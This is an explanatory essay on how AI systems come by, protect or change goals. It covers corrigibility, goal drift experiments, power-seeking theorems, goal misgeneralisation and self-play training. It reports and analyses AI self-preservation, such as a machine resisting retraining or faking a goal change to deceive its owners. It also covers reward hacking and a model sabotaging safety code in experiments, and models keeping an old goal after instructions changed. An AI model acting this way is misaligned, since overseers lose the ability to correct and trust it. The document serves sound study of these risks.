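Scientist AI can estimate for the warehouse manager a 70% chance that the reading will be lower without wanting it to be lower. To make it want that, someone would have to add both a standard for ranking outcomes and a mechanism that chooses actions by how well their expected results score. A program that rates chess positions for television commentators has the standard but not the mechanism, so it never makes a move. The mechanism would also have to keep working when conditions change, so that if a new seal made no difference, the machine would look for another way to bring the reading down. The more the machine knows, the more alternatives it can find, so knowledge makes a goal more effective but does not produce it.

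None of this requires feeling. Bruiger would not call it wanting, and he is right if wanting requires a stake in one's own survival. But the manager who finds the forklifts charging from an unmetered socket has the same problem whether or not it counts as wanting.

A person doesn't have to write the standard, since training can produce one that nobody intended. A machine able to rewrite its own standard would be closer to the agent that gave up on the bill and began studying the weather. The mechanism can be very small, since a few lines of code would be enough to query the predictor for the action most likely to lower the reading, carry out that action, and repeat.

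## Could a machine change the goals it was given?

A machine that can rewrite its own program could, in principle, rewrite the part that sets its final goal. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a rational agent would leave that part alone and try to stop anyone else from changing it. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro expected almost all self-improving systems to behave this way. Bostrom's reason, as *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises it, is that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future.

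A machine deciding whether to change its goal still judges by the old one, as *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) explains. The standard example is a machine that values only paperclips. Suppose it expects to make 100 paperclips if it keeps that goal, and 10 paperclips plus 500 staples if it changes its goal to staples. Its present goal counts only paperclips, so keeping the goal scores 100 and changing it scores 10, even though the machine can predict that its later self would be well satisfied with 500 staples.

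Whether a machine would change its goal depends on which goal it uses to judge the outcome. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) put Omohundro's argument into mathematical form. They concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees the consequences of changing itself and evaluates the future by its current goal. An agent that scored each future by whatever goal it would have by then would compare 100 with 500 and switch to staples. It would score even higher by valuing grains of sand, since so many already exist. Engineers who want a dependable machine therefore have a good reason to build one that protects its goal.

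### Why the machine would resist correction

Suppose the factory's owners realise they need staples and plan to retrain the machine. By its current goal, retraining is worth 10 and carrying on is worth 100, so it has a motive to prevent the retraining. If the owners would scrap a machine they caught resisting, a failed attempt would be worth 0. Resisting with a probability *p* of success therefore has an expected value of 100*p*, which is more than 10 when *p* is above 10%. A machine too weak to have that chance would cooperate, so the owners could learn little from its good behaviour about what it would do once it became more capable.

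A corrigible system lets people correct it, retrain it or switch it off. The paperclip goal does not make a system corrigible, so someone has to design that in. Omohundro similarly described the drives he identified as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

One approach is to make the machine value correction. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) identifies a gap in the usual argument that AI systems will resist being switched off: staying on may help with one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. The same is true of protecting a goal. Suppose accepting retraining is worth 10 to a paperclip-making machine and resisting is worth at most 100. If the machine also values accepting correction at 200, accepting is worth 210. But it now has a reason to provoke corrections, perhaps by bending the paperclips out of shape. Armstrong suggested compensating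 such a machine for exactly what it loses, here 90, so that retraining and carrying on are worth 100 each. The machine then has no reason to resist, but also no reason to repair a broken off switch.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes instead that the machine pursue people's objectives without knowing exactly what they are, as Wright and Sparks (2023) describe in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*. Suppose the machine thinks there is a 60% chance that another batch of paperclips would be worth +10 to the owners and a 40% chance that it would be worth −10. Going ahead is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Letting the owners decide is worth 6 + 0 = 6, because they will allow the batch in the first case and switch the machine off in the second, so the machine lets them keep control of the switch.

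The machine's incentive to consult its owners fades as it becomes more certain of what they want. Once it is sure that they want the batch, consulting them gains nothing, and if they might press the switch by mistake, consulting them is worse than going ahead. Wright and Sparks object instead that people sometimes want things that aren't good, and they would like machines to reason about which goals are worth having. That might prevent some harm, but a machine that judged goals for itself could also judge that its owners were wrong to correct it.

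### Totschnig's reply

In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig thinks that a sufficiently general AI may well change its final goal, whatever its designers intended. He argues that the case for expecting an AI to protect its goals from change rests on questionable assumptions about what goals and values are. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can operate without human guidance, but Totschnig uses the word in Kant's sense, to mean deciding for oneself what to aim at. In an extended abstract of the article, he specifies that he is claiming only that such a machine is possible in general, not that anyone could build one today.

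He thinks an agent's beliefs about the world affect what a goal means and whether the agent considers it valid. He therefore rejects the assumption that these beliefs are entirely separate from what the agent ultimately wants.

Totschnig borrows an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen about what "paperclip" means. Suppose the machine has used up all the world's paper, and all the people who might have clipped it, to make more paperclips. Do the new objects count as paperclips if nobody can ever clip anything with them? A machine that decided they didn't would stop well before that point. Totschnig doubts that a technical definition by alloy and shape would settle the question permanently, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. For example, a modern chemist who received an old order to remove all the phlogiston from a workshop would have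 to guess what the customer wanted.

His argument about validity is more ambitious. He writes that a general AI would understand that a goal has force only if it serves some value, so it would not pursue just any goal people gave it. *Fully Autonomous AI* concludes that both the fear of a paperclip machine and the hope of keeping a superhuman AI under control are unfounded.

Even if goals need values behind them and a general AI would know this, the argument works only if that knowledge changes what the machine does. As before, the machine could know something without wanting to act on it. The paperclip machine could read Totschnig, agree that nothing justifies making paperclips, and still calculate that giving them up would leave it 90 worse off.

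Totschnig makes a good case that there could be machines whose choices depend partly on their judgments about what is worthwhile. But his reply doesn't refute the paperclip case. To conclude that the fear is unfounded, he would have to show that every general AI would be of this kind, and he hasn't.

Defenders of the original argument can say that even these machines never change their final goals. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Häggström discusses the suggestion that an AI might move on from paperclips to something worthier. He answers that its final goal must all along have been something like making paperclips until a worthier goal turned up. Defenders can give this answer for any change of goal, which protects the theory from counterexamples but makes it much less useful for prediction. A machine with that final goal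 could produce the same paperclips for years as a machine whose final goal was only to make paperclips, so observers couldn't tell from the output which goal a machine had.

The computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, imagines the more flexible kind of machine as a hierarchy of goals, with serving humanity at the top and making paperclips lower down. When the world has enough paperclips, the top level picks something else to make. She expects Totschnig to deny that this machine is fully autonomous, because its top level stays fixed, but she thinks many people would call it autonomous anyway. In this report's terms, the machine drops a subgoal but keeps the final goal its developers gave it.

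Totschnig supports his view by noting that people sometimes reorient their lives after coming to see the source of value differently, and he accuses his opponents of modelling future AI on today's machines. Segerdahl (2022), of the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics, suspects that the overall aim of the discussion is to find the right human self-image to project onto future AI, and he asks whether that aim makes sense. This is a fair question for Totschnig, since a machine could have a general understanding of the world without sharing whatever makes people change their lives when their outlook changes.

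### When better knowledge breaks the goal

Totschnig's point about meaning is easier to defend, because it doesn't require a machine to be moved by reasons. De Blanc (2011) had already worked on the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists and how those things behave. If the agent adopts a better ontology that leaves out things its goal refers to, it has what de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. In his example, programmers give an agent the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which they specify through the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, it has to work out what its goal refers to.

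The protection argument doesn't help this agent. It may try to keep its old goal, but several translations could each count as that goal. The agent can't use the old goal to choose between them, because that goal only scores states described in the old way.

De Blanc tested a method of translating goals on a very simple agent, which believes it is in a corridor of four squares and aims to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A program searched for the match between the two corridors that best preserved what the agent would see on each square and where each step would take it. It matched the old right-hand end to the new one, so the goal survived. But it matched the middle square of the new corridor about half to the old second square and half to the old third. If the goal had been to stand on the second square, the middle square would have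 been worth about 0.5, a value that nobody chose. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which mean the same thing under any theory. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about changes in the world, and the agent might manipulate the readings instead. The warehouse agent with its electricity meter had this fault.

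In a passage that *Fully Autonomous AI* quotes from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom accepts that an AI might suffer ontological crises, but hopes that it could come to understand its final value better while that value stayed essentially the same. He left open how to achieve this. Totschnig thinks that reinterpreting a goal is, for practical purposes, the same as setting one's own goal. That seems too generous, because although the agent in the corridor may end up on a square that its programmers didn't expect, it got there by trying to follow their instructions.

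### Machines with no goal to look up

The paperclip calculation assumes that the machine has a goal it can consult. A chess program has a rule for scoring positions, but nobody can find a line in a language model that states its goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the many values implicit in the texts used to train these models can't be reduced to a single utility function (the U in the formula for expected utility). It also argues that a superintelligence would retain its many values, because they keep an intelligent system adaptable in an unpredictable world.

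Omohundro expected the opposite, that self-improving systems would clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. The usual argument is that inconsistent preferences can make an agent lose money. An agent that would pay to swap staples for paperclips, paperclips for pins, and pins for staples would end up with the staples it started with and less money. However, an agent can have many values without having circular preferences, and it may also protect those values. Most people who love their families would refuse a pill that ended that love, and they don't need a utility function to decide. Without an explicit goal, the comparison of 100 with 10 no longer applies, but an agent may still have some motive to resist change.

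Whether a machine would object to a change in its goals also depends on the form of those goals. Dennis points out that in some branches of AI, a goal is a state that the machine either reaches or doesn't, such as having *enough* paperclips. If ten are enough, and the machine is confident it will still make ten after the change, it has no reason to object.

### Changing a goal to strike a bargain

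A machine can sometimes achieve more of its original goal by adopting a new one. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip machine whose programmers are thinking of switching it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would realise that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its goal to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips. If being switched off means 0 paperclips and the new goal means 60, changing the goal is the better choice by the standard of the old one.

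This works only if other people or machines can at least partly observe the new goal, for example by reading the code. Faking the change would serve the old goal even better, if the machine could do it undetected. A machine powerful enough to ignore everyone else would not need to bargain. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives a similar exception, in which an agent changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, which makes others more willing to deal with it.

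A series of sensible bargains can leave a machine working against its original goal. In another example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip machine and a thumbtack machine ally, and each adopts a goal that weights both products equally. They then meet a stronger machine whose goal is more thumbtacks and fewer paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt that goal. They agree, because the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips under their shared goal. The paperclip machine has now accepted two changes that each looked worthwhile at the time, and its goal has become to have fewer paperclips. It could have guarded against this by making itself unwilling to accept any later change that its original goal would reject, but then its allies would have had less reason to trust it.

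These machines come close to setting their own final goals. They deliberate before adopting a new goal, and afterwards they pursue it for its own sake. But they adopt it as a means to the old one, so the choice can still be traced to the people who wanted paperclips.

### Goals that drift

The protection argument covers only changes a machine foresees. Dennis observes that no agent has a perfect model of the world, so even one that would never knowingly change its goal might do so by mistake. For example, it might install an update to save memory and start making staples instead. Further training can also change a model's goals without the model choosing to change them, and so can the notes an AI agent keeps about its past work.

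*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) says that an agent can drift from its instructions as biases build up in its memory, and that repeated summarising can alter the strength of a recorded preference. The warehouse agent might note that the manager wants lower bills if the staff stay warm, shorten this to "wants lower bills", and later to "minimise bills". *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that such drift can build up over hundreds or thousands of interactions without a detectable fault at any single step. It cites simulations in which behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, though it treats that figure as a rough order of magnitude. Memory can also help an agent keep to its goal. According to *From Storage to Experience* (2026), agents often lose sight of their overall objective while choosing steps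 that make sense locally, and storing a statement of the goal reduces this.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift directly by having language models manage portfolios in a simulated stock market. The models had written instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. They then received emails and news stories promoting the other goal, but no order to switch to it. The drift score was the fall in the share of the budget invested in stocks that served the assigned goal, so a fall from 80% to 60% scored 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, models told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling the models emphatically that this was their only goal greatly reduced the drift.

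A harder test checked whether a subgoal can turn into a lasting goal. The agent first had to make money as a step towards cutting emissions, then switch to cutting them. The longer the money-making phase, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its purchases in 240 runs. Agents were also worse at selling the old stocks than at choosing new ones. When the experimenters asked GPT-4o mini at the end what its goal was, it usually gave the wrong one.

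To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the money-making phase with filler text of the same length, and most of the drift went away. When they instead kept the incoming messages and replaced the agent's past replies with gibberish, drift increased with the number of gibberish replies. This suggests that the agents were copying their own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant. If so, the agents kept buying high-emission stocks because they had done so for many rounds, not because they had reconsidered their goal.

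*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with newer models. Under pressure alone, all of them kept to the profit goal for 30 rounds, apart from minor fluctuations. But when they took over a portfolio and transcript from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several drifted too, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. A model that keeps to its goal by itself may therefore pick up another agent's drift when they share work. The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the models were instructed to put insured patients first and pressured to put the sickest first. Drifting would have been more humane in that case, and a drift score can't distinguish an agent that loses track of its instructions from one that objects to them.

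Both sets of experiments gave the agents a choice between two simple goals and tested goals that came from written instructions. Goals that come from training might be more stable. Arike and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being told to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also released newer models since the two sets of experiments.

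Menon and colleagues warn that an agent that resists drifting from its goal may also resist correction. In one test, they rewrote the instructions halfway through, changing the goal from maximising profit to lowering emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit, although a version of the same Claude model that reasons before answering usually switched. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models that carried on had missed the change or ignored it, and owners would see the same behaviour from a machine that was protecting its goal.

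## How could a machine get a goal that nobody gave it?

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that a machine may pursue a purpose its owners never intended. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener compared such machines to the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", which grants a father's wish for £200 through compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Because a fast machine may finish its work before anyone understands what it is doing, Wiener wanted people to make sure beforehand that they had given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

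Wiener rejected the common view that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put in. His counterexample was a checkers (draughts) program written by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, which could beat Samuel after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Samuel had given it the rules and a list of features of a position that might matter, and the program had worked out how much weight to give each one.

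Samuel did not think his program proved Wiener's point, and he replied in *Science* that September. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer". He made an exception for the occasional malfunction. He thought anyone who disagreed had to believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion too.

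Samuel never came to agree with Wiener. Two decades after their argument, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on an essay that Wiener had written in 1952 and called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". Wiener had changed his own mind before the two argued. In the 1952 essay he still thought machines were dangerous only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", which is close to what Samuel told him eight years later.

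The bottle factory example can't settle the argument, because the owner asked for as many bottles as possible, so the goal was his, however foolish. Refuting Samuel requires a machine with a goal that its programmer neither intended nor implied. A machine might adopt a subgoal, learn the wrong goal in training, or be built to set itself tasks. Of these, only learning the wrong goal clearly refutes him.

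### Staying on

The warehouse agent asked for access to the heating schedule because that would help it cut the bill. Some subgoals would help with almost any goal. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a machine that proves theorems, which could spend money on computers or research assistants. A machine that counts grains of sand could use money too, and neither machine would make much progress if someone switched it off. Omohundro and Bostrom concluded that capable machines with very different final goals would tend to share certain subgoals, including survival, acquiring resources and protecting the final goal. This conclusion, called the instrumental convergence thesis, has exceptions, since a machine whose only goal is to do nothing has little use for money.

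*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a mathematical version of the claim that staying on serves most goals. For example, suppose that switching a machine off leads to one outcome, while a machine that stays on can choose any of three others: making paperclips, making staples or counting sand. The machine's goal gives the four outcomes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, with 4 the best. Being off is best in six of the 24 possible orders, and in the other 18 the machine must stay on to reach the best outcome. If every order is equally likely, the chance that the machine does best by staying on is therefore 3 in 4, even if it has no fear of death. With 99 outcomes to choose from instead of three, the chance would be 99 in 100.

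The theorem holds even if the values aren't drawn at random. Turner and colleagues take any set of values and consider all the ways of shuffling them among the outcomes. Whenever a shuffle makes being off the best outcome, swapping its value with that of paperclips gives another shuffle in which staying on is better. At least as many shuffles therefore favour staying on as favour being off. The proof extends this to machines that move through large networks of states, as long as the options on one side include a relabelled copy of the options on the other. In the video game Pac-Man, one of their examples, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck with a single "game over" screen, whereas a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of other situations. Most ways of scoring the game therefore favour staying alive, including ways that have nothing to do with the usual points.

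Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as, roughly, how well a machine starting there could do on average across many goals. If each outcome's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 0.5 and being free to choose among three outcomes has a power of 0.75. But the more powerful position isn't always the better one to head for. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a fork where one path leads to a power of 0.75 and the other to about 0.67, yet the second path is better for two-thirds of randomly chosen goals. Heading for the position with more options can take a machine out of its way, just as flying through an airport with many connections doesn't help a passenger who could take a direct flight.

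### What the count leaves out

In the small case, the machine's goal was picked at random. Real machines get their goals from training, and developers try to produce particular ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this. Their "most" counts goals without considering how likely each one is, and their results cover only machines that choose perfectly in finite settings. Bales and colleagues add that the important question is whether staying switched on helps with the goals that future systems will actually have, rather than with most possible goals.

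The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the same objection with a story. He meets an old lady whom he could help across the street or rob. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those two values were swapped, he would rob her. He could also blackmail or murder her, so most ways of reassigning his values among these actions would make him a criminal. Nobody would conclude that he was lucky to turn out decent, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random.

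Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how one describes the options. Suppose that, instead of switching off, the machine can enter a closed network of states in which it does nothing but count sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals are best served by entering it and never leaving. In the small case, adding nine kinds of sheep would mean that nine of the 12 outcomes involve sheep, and the chance that the machine prefers one of them would be 3 in 4. A sensible machine would probably see that all the sheep are much the same, in which case counting outcomes is a poor guide to what it would do. If counting were a good guide, engineers could make machines safe just by telling them about sheep.

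A defender of the theorem can reply that paperclips, staples and sand differ in ways that might well be relevant to a goal, while kinds of sheep don't. That seems like common sense to me, but it is a claim about which goals machines are likely to have, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed not to need such a claim.

In "Instrumental Divergence" (2024), Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a machine's desires are chosen at random, and asks how it would then tend to act. He finds that a rational agent of this kind would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, protect its desires and give it more choices later. He finds no similar tendency for it to gather resources or improve itself, and he thinks the tendencies he does find give only weak support to fears of catastrophe. Thorstad reports that Gallow also argues that disempowering people might reduce the machine's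 options, because it would have fewer agents to deal with. But Bales and colleagues point out that these negative results also assume random desires. If training doesn't produce random goals, the results can't show that trained machines will leave resources alone.

Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis. He treats the random draw as an expression of our ignorance about a machine's goals, not as a theory of where they come from, and argues that power is useful for most goals. He also proves that we often can't rank a machine's options by power without knowing something about its goal. For example, whether a workshop or an observatory gives a machine more power depends on whether its goal is to make things or to look at them. The thesis predicts more about a machine with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because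 a machine that could bring about any outcome could achieve any goal. Nobody has yet observed such a machine, and the thesis is of little help in predicting what a more limited one, such as a warehouse agent, would do.

A machine could also want some power without wanting all of it. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone who argues that useful subgoals will lead to catastrophe must therefore assume that the machine cares too little about anything else to limit its pursuit of power.

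All of this is consistent with Samuel's view. If a machine stays on because it can't count sand while it is off, then staying on is a subsidiary intention that the machine derived by following its programmer's rule to choose whatever scores best. The programmer may be surprised, and Wiener was right that a surprise can do damage before anyone reacts. But if the programmer removed the goal of counting sand, the machine would lose its reason to stay on.

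### The saw and the bed

Willem Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, draws on Aristotle to reach a similar view of subgoals. Aristotle thought that an acorn has within itself the end of becoming an oak. A bed is for sleeping on only because people make and use it for that. Fourie classes AI systems with the bed, however complicated their inner workings, because their ends come from design, training and use.

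Fourie explains subgoals by what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity. Aristotle's example was a saw. Nobody has to make one, but if a saw is to cut wood, it has to be made of something hard, such as iron. Similarly, if a machine is to pursue some end over a long period, it may have to keep running and secure a supply of energy. Fourie adds that training, users' requests and infrastructure can combine by chance to produce behaviour that looks like a subgoal, although the machine's end doesn't require it. He concludes that people should manage subgoals as normal features of advanced AI rather than as faults that engineers could eliminate.

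Hypothetical necessity makes something necessary only for a given purpose, as iron is for a saw but not for a sponge, so engineers have more room than this suggests. An agent with ten minutes to suggest savings for one warehouse doesn't need to survive until next year, so its developers can remove the subgoal of survival by keeping the task short. Fourie's advice fits better where customers want an agent to run for months.

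Fourie's comparison with the bed has a bigger problem. Developers sometimes find that a machine has learned a different goal from the one they intended because they trained it on the wrong examples, whereas a carpenter who tests a bed on the wrong sleepers doesn't change what the bed is for.

### The coin at the end of the level

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues published an experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level, jumps over pits, dodges monsters and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The pits and monsters change from level to level, but the coin is always at the far right. The researchers trained agents on the game by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Then they put the coin in random places. The agents still jumped over the pits and dodged the monsters, but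 they often ran straight past the coin to the right-hand end of the level.

The warehouse developers mistakenly scored their agent by the meter reading, whereas Langosco and colleagues rewarded their agents for what they wanted them to do, which was to get the coin. But on every training level, an agent that aimed for the far right would have earned the same reward as one that aimed for the coin, so the rewards could not favour either aim. The agents probably learned to go right because that is easier than learning to recognise a coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and it produces what this report calls an unintended learned goal.

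Langosco and colleagues also found that putting the coin in a random place in only 2% of the training levels made the agents noticeably better at going for it.

Another of the team's experiments makes it harder to argue that the agents had only a habit of running right, and no goal. The team trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner of a maze. When the cheese was moved, the agents still tended to go to the corner, even though the way there through an unfamiliar maze often leads left or down. In 2023 a team that included Alexander Turner, who had worked on the power-seeking theorem, looked inside a network trained on a similar maze. The network headed sometimes for the cheese and sometimes for the corner, depending on the situation, and the team could partly redirect it by altering a few internal signals that tracked the cheese. A trained system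 may therefore have several goals and act on different ones in different situations.

Subgoals can also turn into unintended goals. Thorstad describes agents that learned to open chests with keys. When they were put somewhere with plenty of keys, they collected the keys and ignored the chests. Bales and colleagues mention an agent that learned to pick up shields as protection from monsters and kept picking them up where there were no monsters. The agents first collected keys and shields only because they helped with something else, but kept collecting them when they no longer helped. If staying on became a goal in the same way, a machine might resist being switched off even when its assigned task gave it no reason to, and taking away the task would not end the resistance.

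Samuel has no good answer to these cases. Nobody intended the CoinRun agents to run to the empty end of a level, and that aim doesn't follow from the intention that they collect coins. He did allow for malfunctions, but the training program ran as its programmers had written it, and the agents it produced played the training levels well. The goal was shaped by levels the researchers chose, so he could still say, correctly, that nothing came out that hadn't been put in. But the researchers didn't intend that goal, any more than a typist intends her typing errors.

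### The same mistake in language models

Thorstad thinks language models are much less likely to go wrong this way. The agents that hoarded keys were very simple, whereas a language model learns from text on almost every subject and can explain why it would be silly to collect keys and ignore the chests. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

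He is right that broad training helps, as the levels with a random coin suggest. The refusal is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the model knows what people want.

An early example from a language model was harmless. In 2022 Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google's DeepMind showed a model called Gopher ten short dialogues in which a computer had to evaluate an expression such as *x* + *y* − 3. Each expression had two unknown numbers, and the computer asked the user for them before answering. Gopher then produced the right questions for expressions with one or three unknowns. But when there were none, it still produced a question before answering, such as what 6 was when the expression was 6 + 2. Asking questions had been a way to reach the answer in the dialogues, and the model kept doing it when it was unnecessary.

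Later experiments changed the models themselves. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 programming exchanges in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. The model then gave sinister answers to questions unrelated to programming, for instance that AI should enslave people. It did so about 20% of the time on a small set of questions the researchers had selected, while the original model never did. In a comparison experiment, the assistant's code was the same, but the users in the training exchanges said they needed insecure code for a class on computer security. The sinister answers did not appear after this training.

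Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar pattern later that year, using programming tasks from the company's own training. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on such tasks, for example by making a test stop before it could report a failure. They then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also started to misbehave in other settings. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the project in 12% of trials. If they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour went away.

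In both experiments, as in CoinRun, the training fitted more than one explanation. An assistant that hands over unsafe code without saying so might be malicious, but if the code is for a class, the assistant is being helpful. The models seem to have adopted the character that best explained the examples. It is less clear that they acquired a goal, because giving a sinister answer one time in five does not amount to reliably tending towards an outcome. A changed character could lead to different aims in different conversations.

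Thorstad can fairly say that no known example of goal misgeneralisation comes close to a machine that aims to disempower humanity. But broader training helps only with the differences that developers can include in it. They can put a coin anywhere, but it is much harder to include a realistic situation in which people can no longer switch the machine off, which is where an unintended goal would matter most.

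### Machines that choose what to practise

Some researchers deliberately build machines that come up with their own goals. They call them autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". They build them because a robot rewarded only for making a cup of tea will almost never make one by accident, so it gets almost no rewards to learn from. A toddler in the same kitchen bangs pans, opens drawers and pours water on the floor, and some of what the toddler learns will be useful later.

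An autotelic machine needs a goal generator, which proposes things to try. The simplest kind picks from a range that the programmers have defined, such as all the places on a table where a robot arm could push a block. In 2020 Cédric Colas and colleagues described IMAGINE, a system that could go beyond a predefined range. It learned from descriptions of what it had done in a simulated playroom and recombined the words into new goals. For example, after learning to grow animals, it could set itself the goal of growing a plant and experiment to find out how.

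The machine also needs a policy, a rule for choosing actions. An ordinary policy takes only the situation *s* as input and gives a probability for each action *a*, written π(*a* | *s*). An autotelic machine's policy also takes the goal *g* as input, so it is written π(*a* | *s*, *g*). One network can then learn to reach many goals, and practice at one may help with another. The machine can also learn from failed attempts. If the robot tries to push the block to the left edge of the table and it ends up at the right edge, the training program can relabel the attempt as a successful push to the right.

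Finally, the machine has to choose which goal to practise. Picking the hardest goals would waste time on things it can't yet do, and picking the easiest would waste time on things it can already do. A common solution is to favour the goals on which its success rate is changing fastest, which researchers call learning progress:

P(*g*) = |change in success on *g*| / sum of the changes on all goals

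Suppose a machine's success rate stays at 0.10 on one goal, rises from 0.40 to 0.60 on a second and rises from 0.95 to 0.96 on a third. The changes are 0, 0.20 and 0.01, which add up to 0.21. The machine therefore practises the goals with probabilities of 0, 0.95 and 0.05.

The formula ignores whether a change is up or down, so if the machine starts to forget a goal it has mastered, it goes back to practising it. The formula also stops the machine from getting stuck on things it can never learn. A machine that sought out whatever it could not predict might watch television static for ever, but one that followed learning progress would soon move on, because it would never get better at predicting the static. However, a goal with a probability of 0 would never be picked again, even once the machine had learned enough to attempt it. Designers therefore usually have the machine pick a goal at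 random some of the time. If it did so 20% of the time, the probabilities above would become about 0.07, 0.83 and 0.10.

### A model that writes its own exams

Andrew Zhao and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models in *Absolute Zero* (2025). Developers normally train models to reason by giving them problems that people have collected. In Absolute Zero, one model invents programming puzzles as the proposer and tries to answer them as the solver. In some puzzles, the solver is given a short program and must find the output for a particular input, or an input that would produce a particular output. In others, it is given examples of inputs and outputs and must write the program. A computer runs the code to check the answers, so nobody has to mark them.

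The solver earns a reward for correct answers, and the proposer earns one for puzzles that are hard but possible. If the solver succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts, the proposer gets 1 − *p*, except that it gets nothing when *p* is 0. If the solver makes eight attempts at each puzzle, for example, a puzzle it solves twice earns the proposer 0.75, one it solves seven times earns 0.125, and one it always or never solves earns nothing. As the solver improves, old puzzles stop earning the proposer a reward, so it has to find harder ones.

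Zhao and colleagues started with a model that had already learned from a great deal of human text and code, but gave it no further problems written by people. Its average score on standard programming and mathematics tests rose by about ten percentage points. They also reported an "uh-oh moment", in which a version built on Meta's Llama model, while inventing a puzzle, wrote that its aim was to outsmart other machines and less intelligent humans. The statement is alarming, but the model's task was to invent puzzles that defeat a solver, and one odd passage doesn't show that it would try to outsmart anyone outside the exercise.

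Other groups soon varied the design. In R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues released in August 2025, one copy of a model sets mathematical questions and another answers them. The questioner gets the highest reward when the answerer seems to be right about half the time. No program checks the answers, so R-Zero treats the model's most common answer as correct. These answers became less reliable as the questions got harder. In December 2025, researchers at Meta described a system in which a single model plants bugs in real software and then learns to repair them.

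No programmer thought of the individual puzzles, so in a modest sense they are the machine's own. But people wrote the formula that determines which puzzles are worth proposing, and they chose the starting model, the programming language and when to stop. Similarly, the robot arm's designers decided that learning progress was worth pursuing. Samuel could call all these goals subsidiary intentions, like the moves of his checkers program, which he hadn't thought of either. Deutsch holds that thinking is mainly a matter of choosing one's motives, so he would presumably say that these machines choose what to practise without choosing the purpose.

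To let a machine choose its outermost objective, engineers could add a part that selects between different formulas, but as in Dennis's hierarchy of goals, the top level would stay fixed. In 1960 Wiener expected machines to climb through levels of this kind, first improving their play and then the policy behind it, and he saw no definite limit to how high they could go. However many levels engineers add, the question of who set the top one remains.

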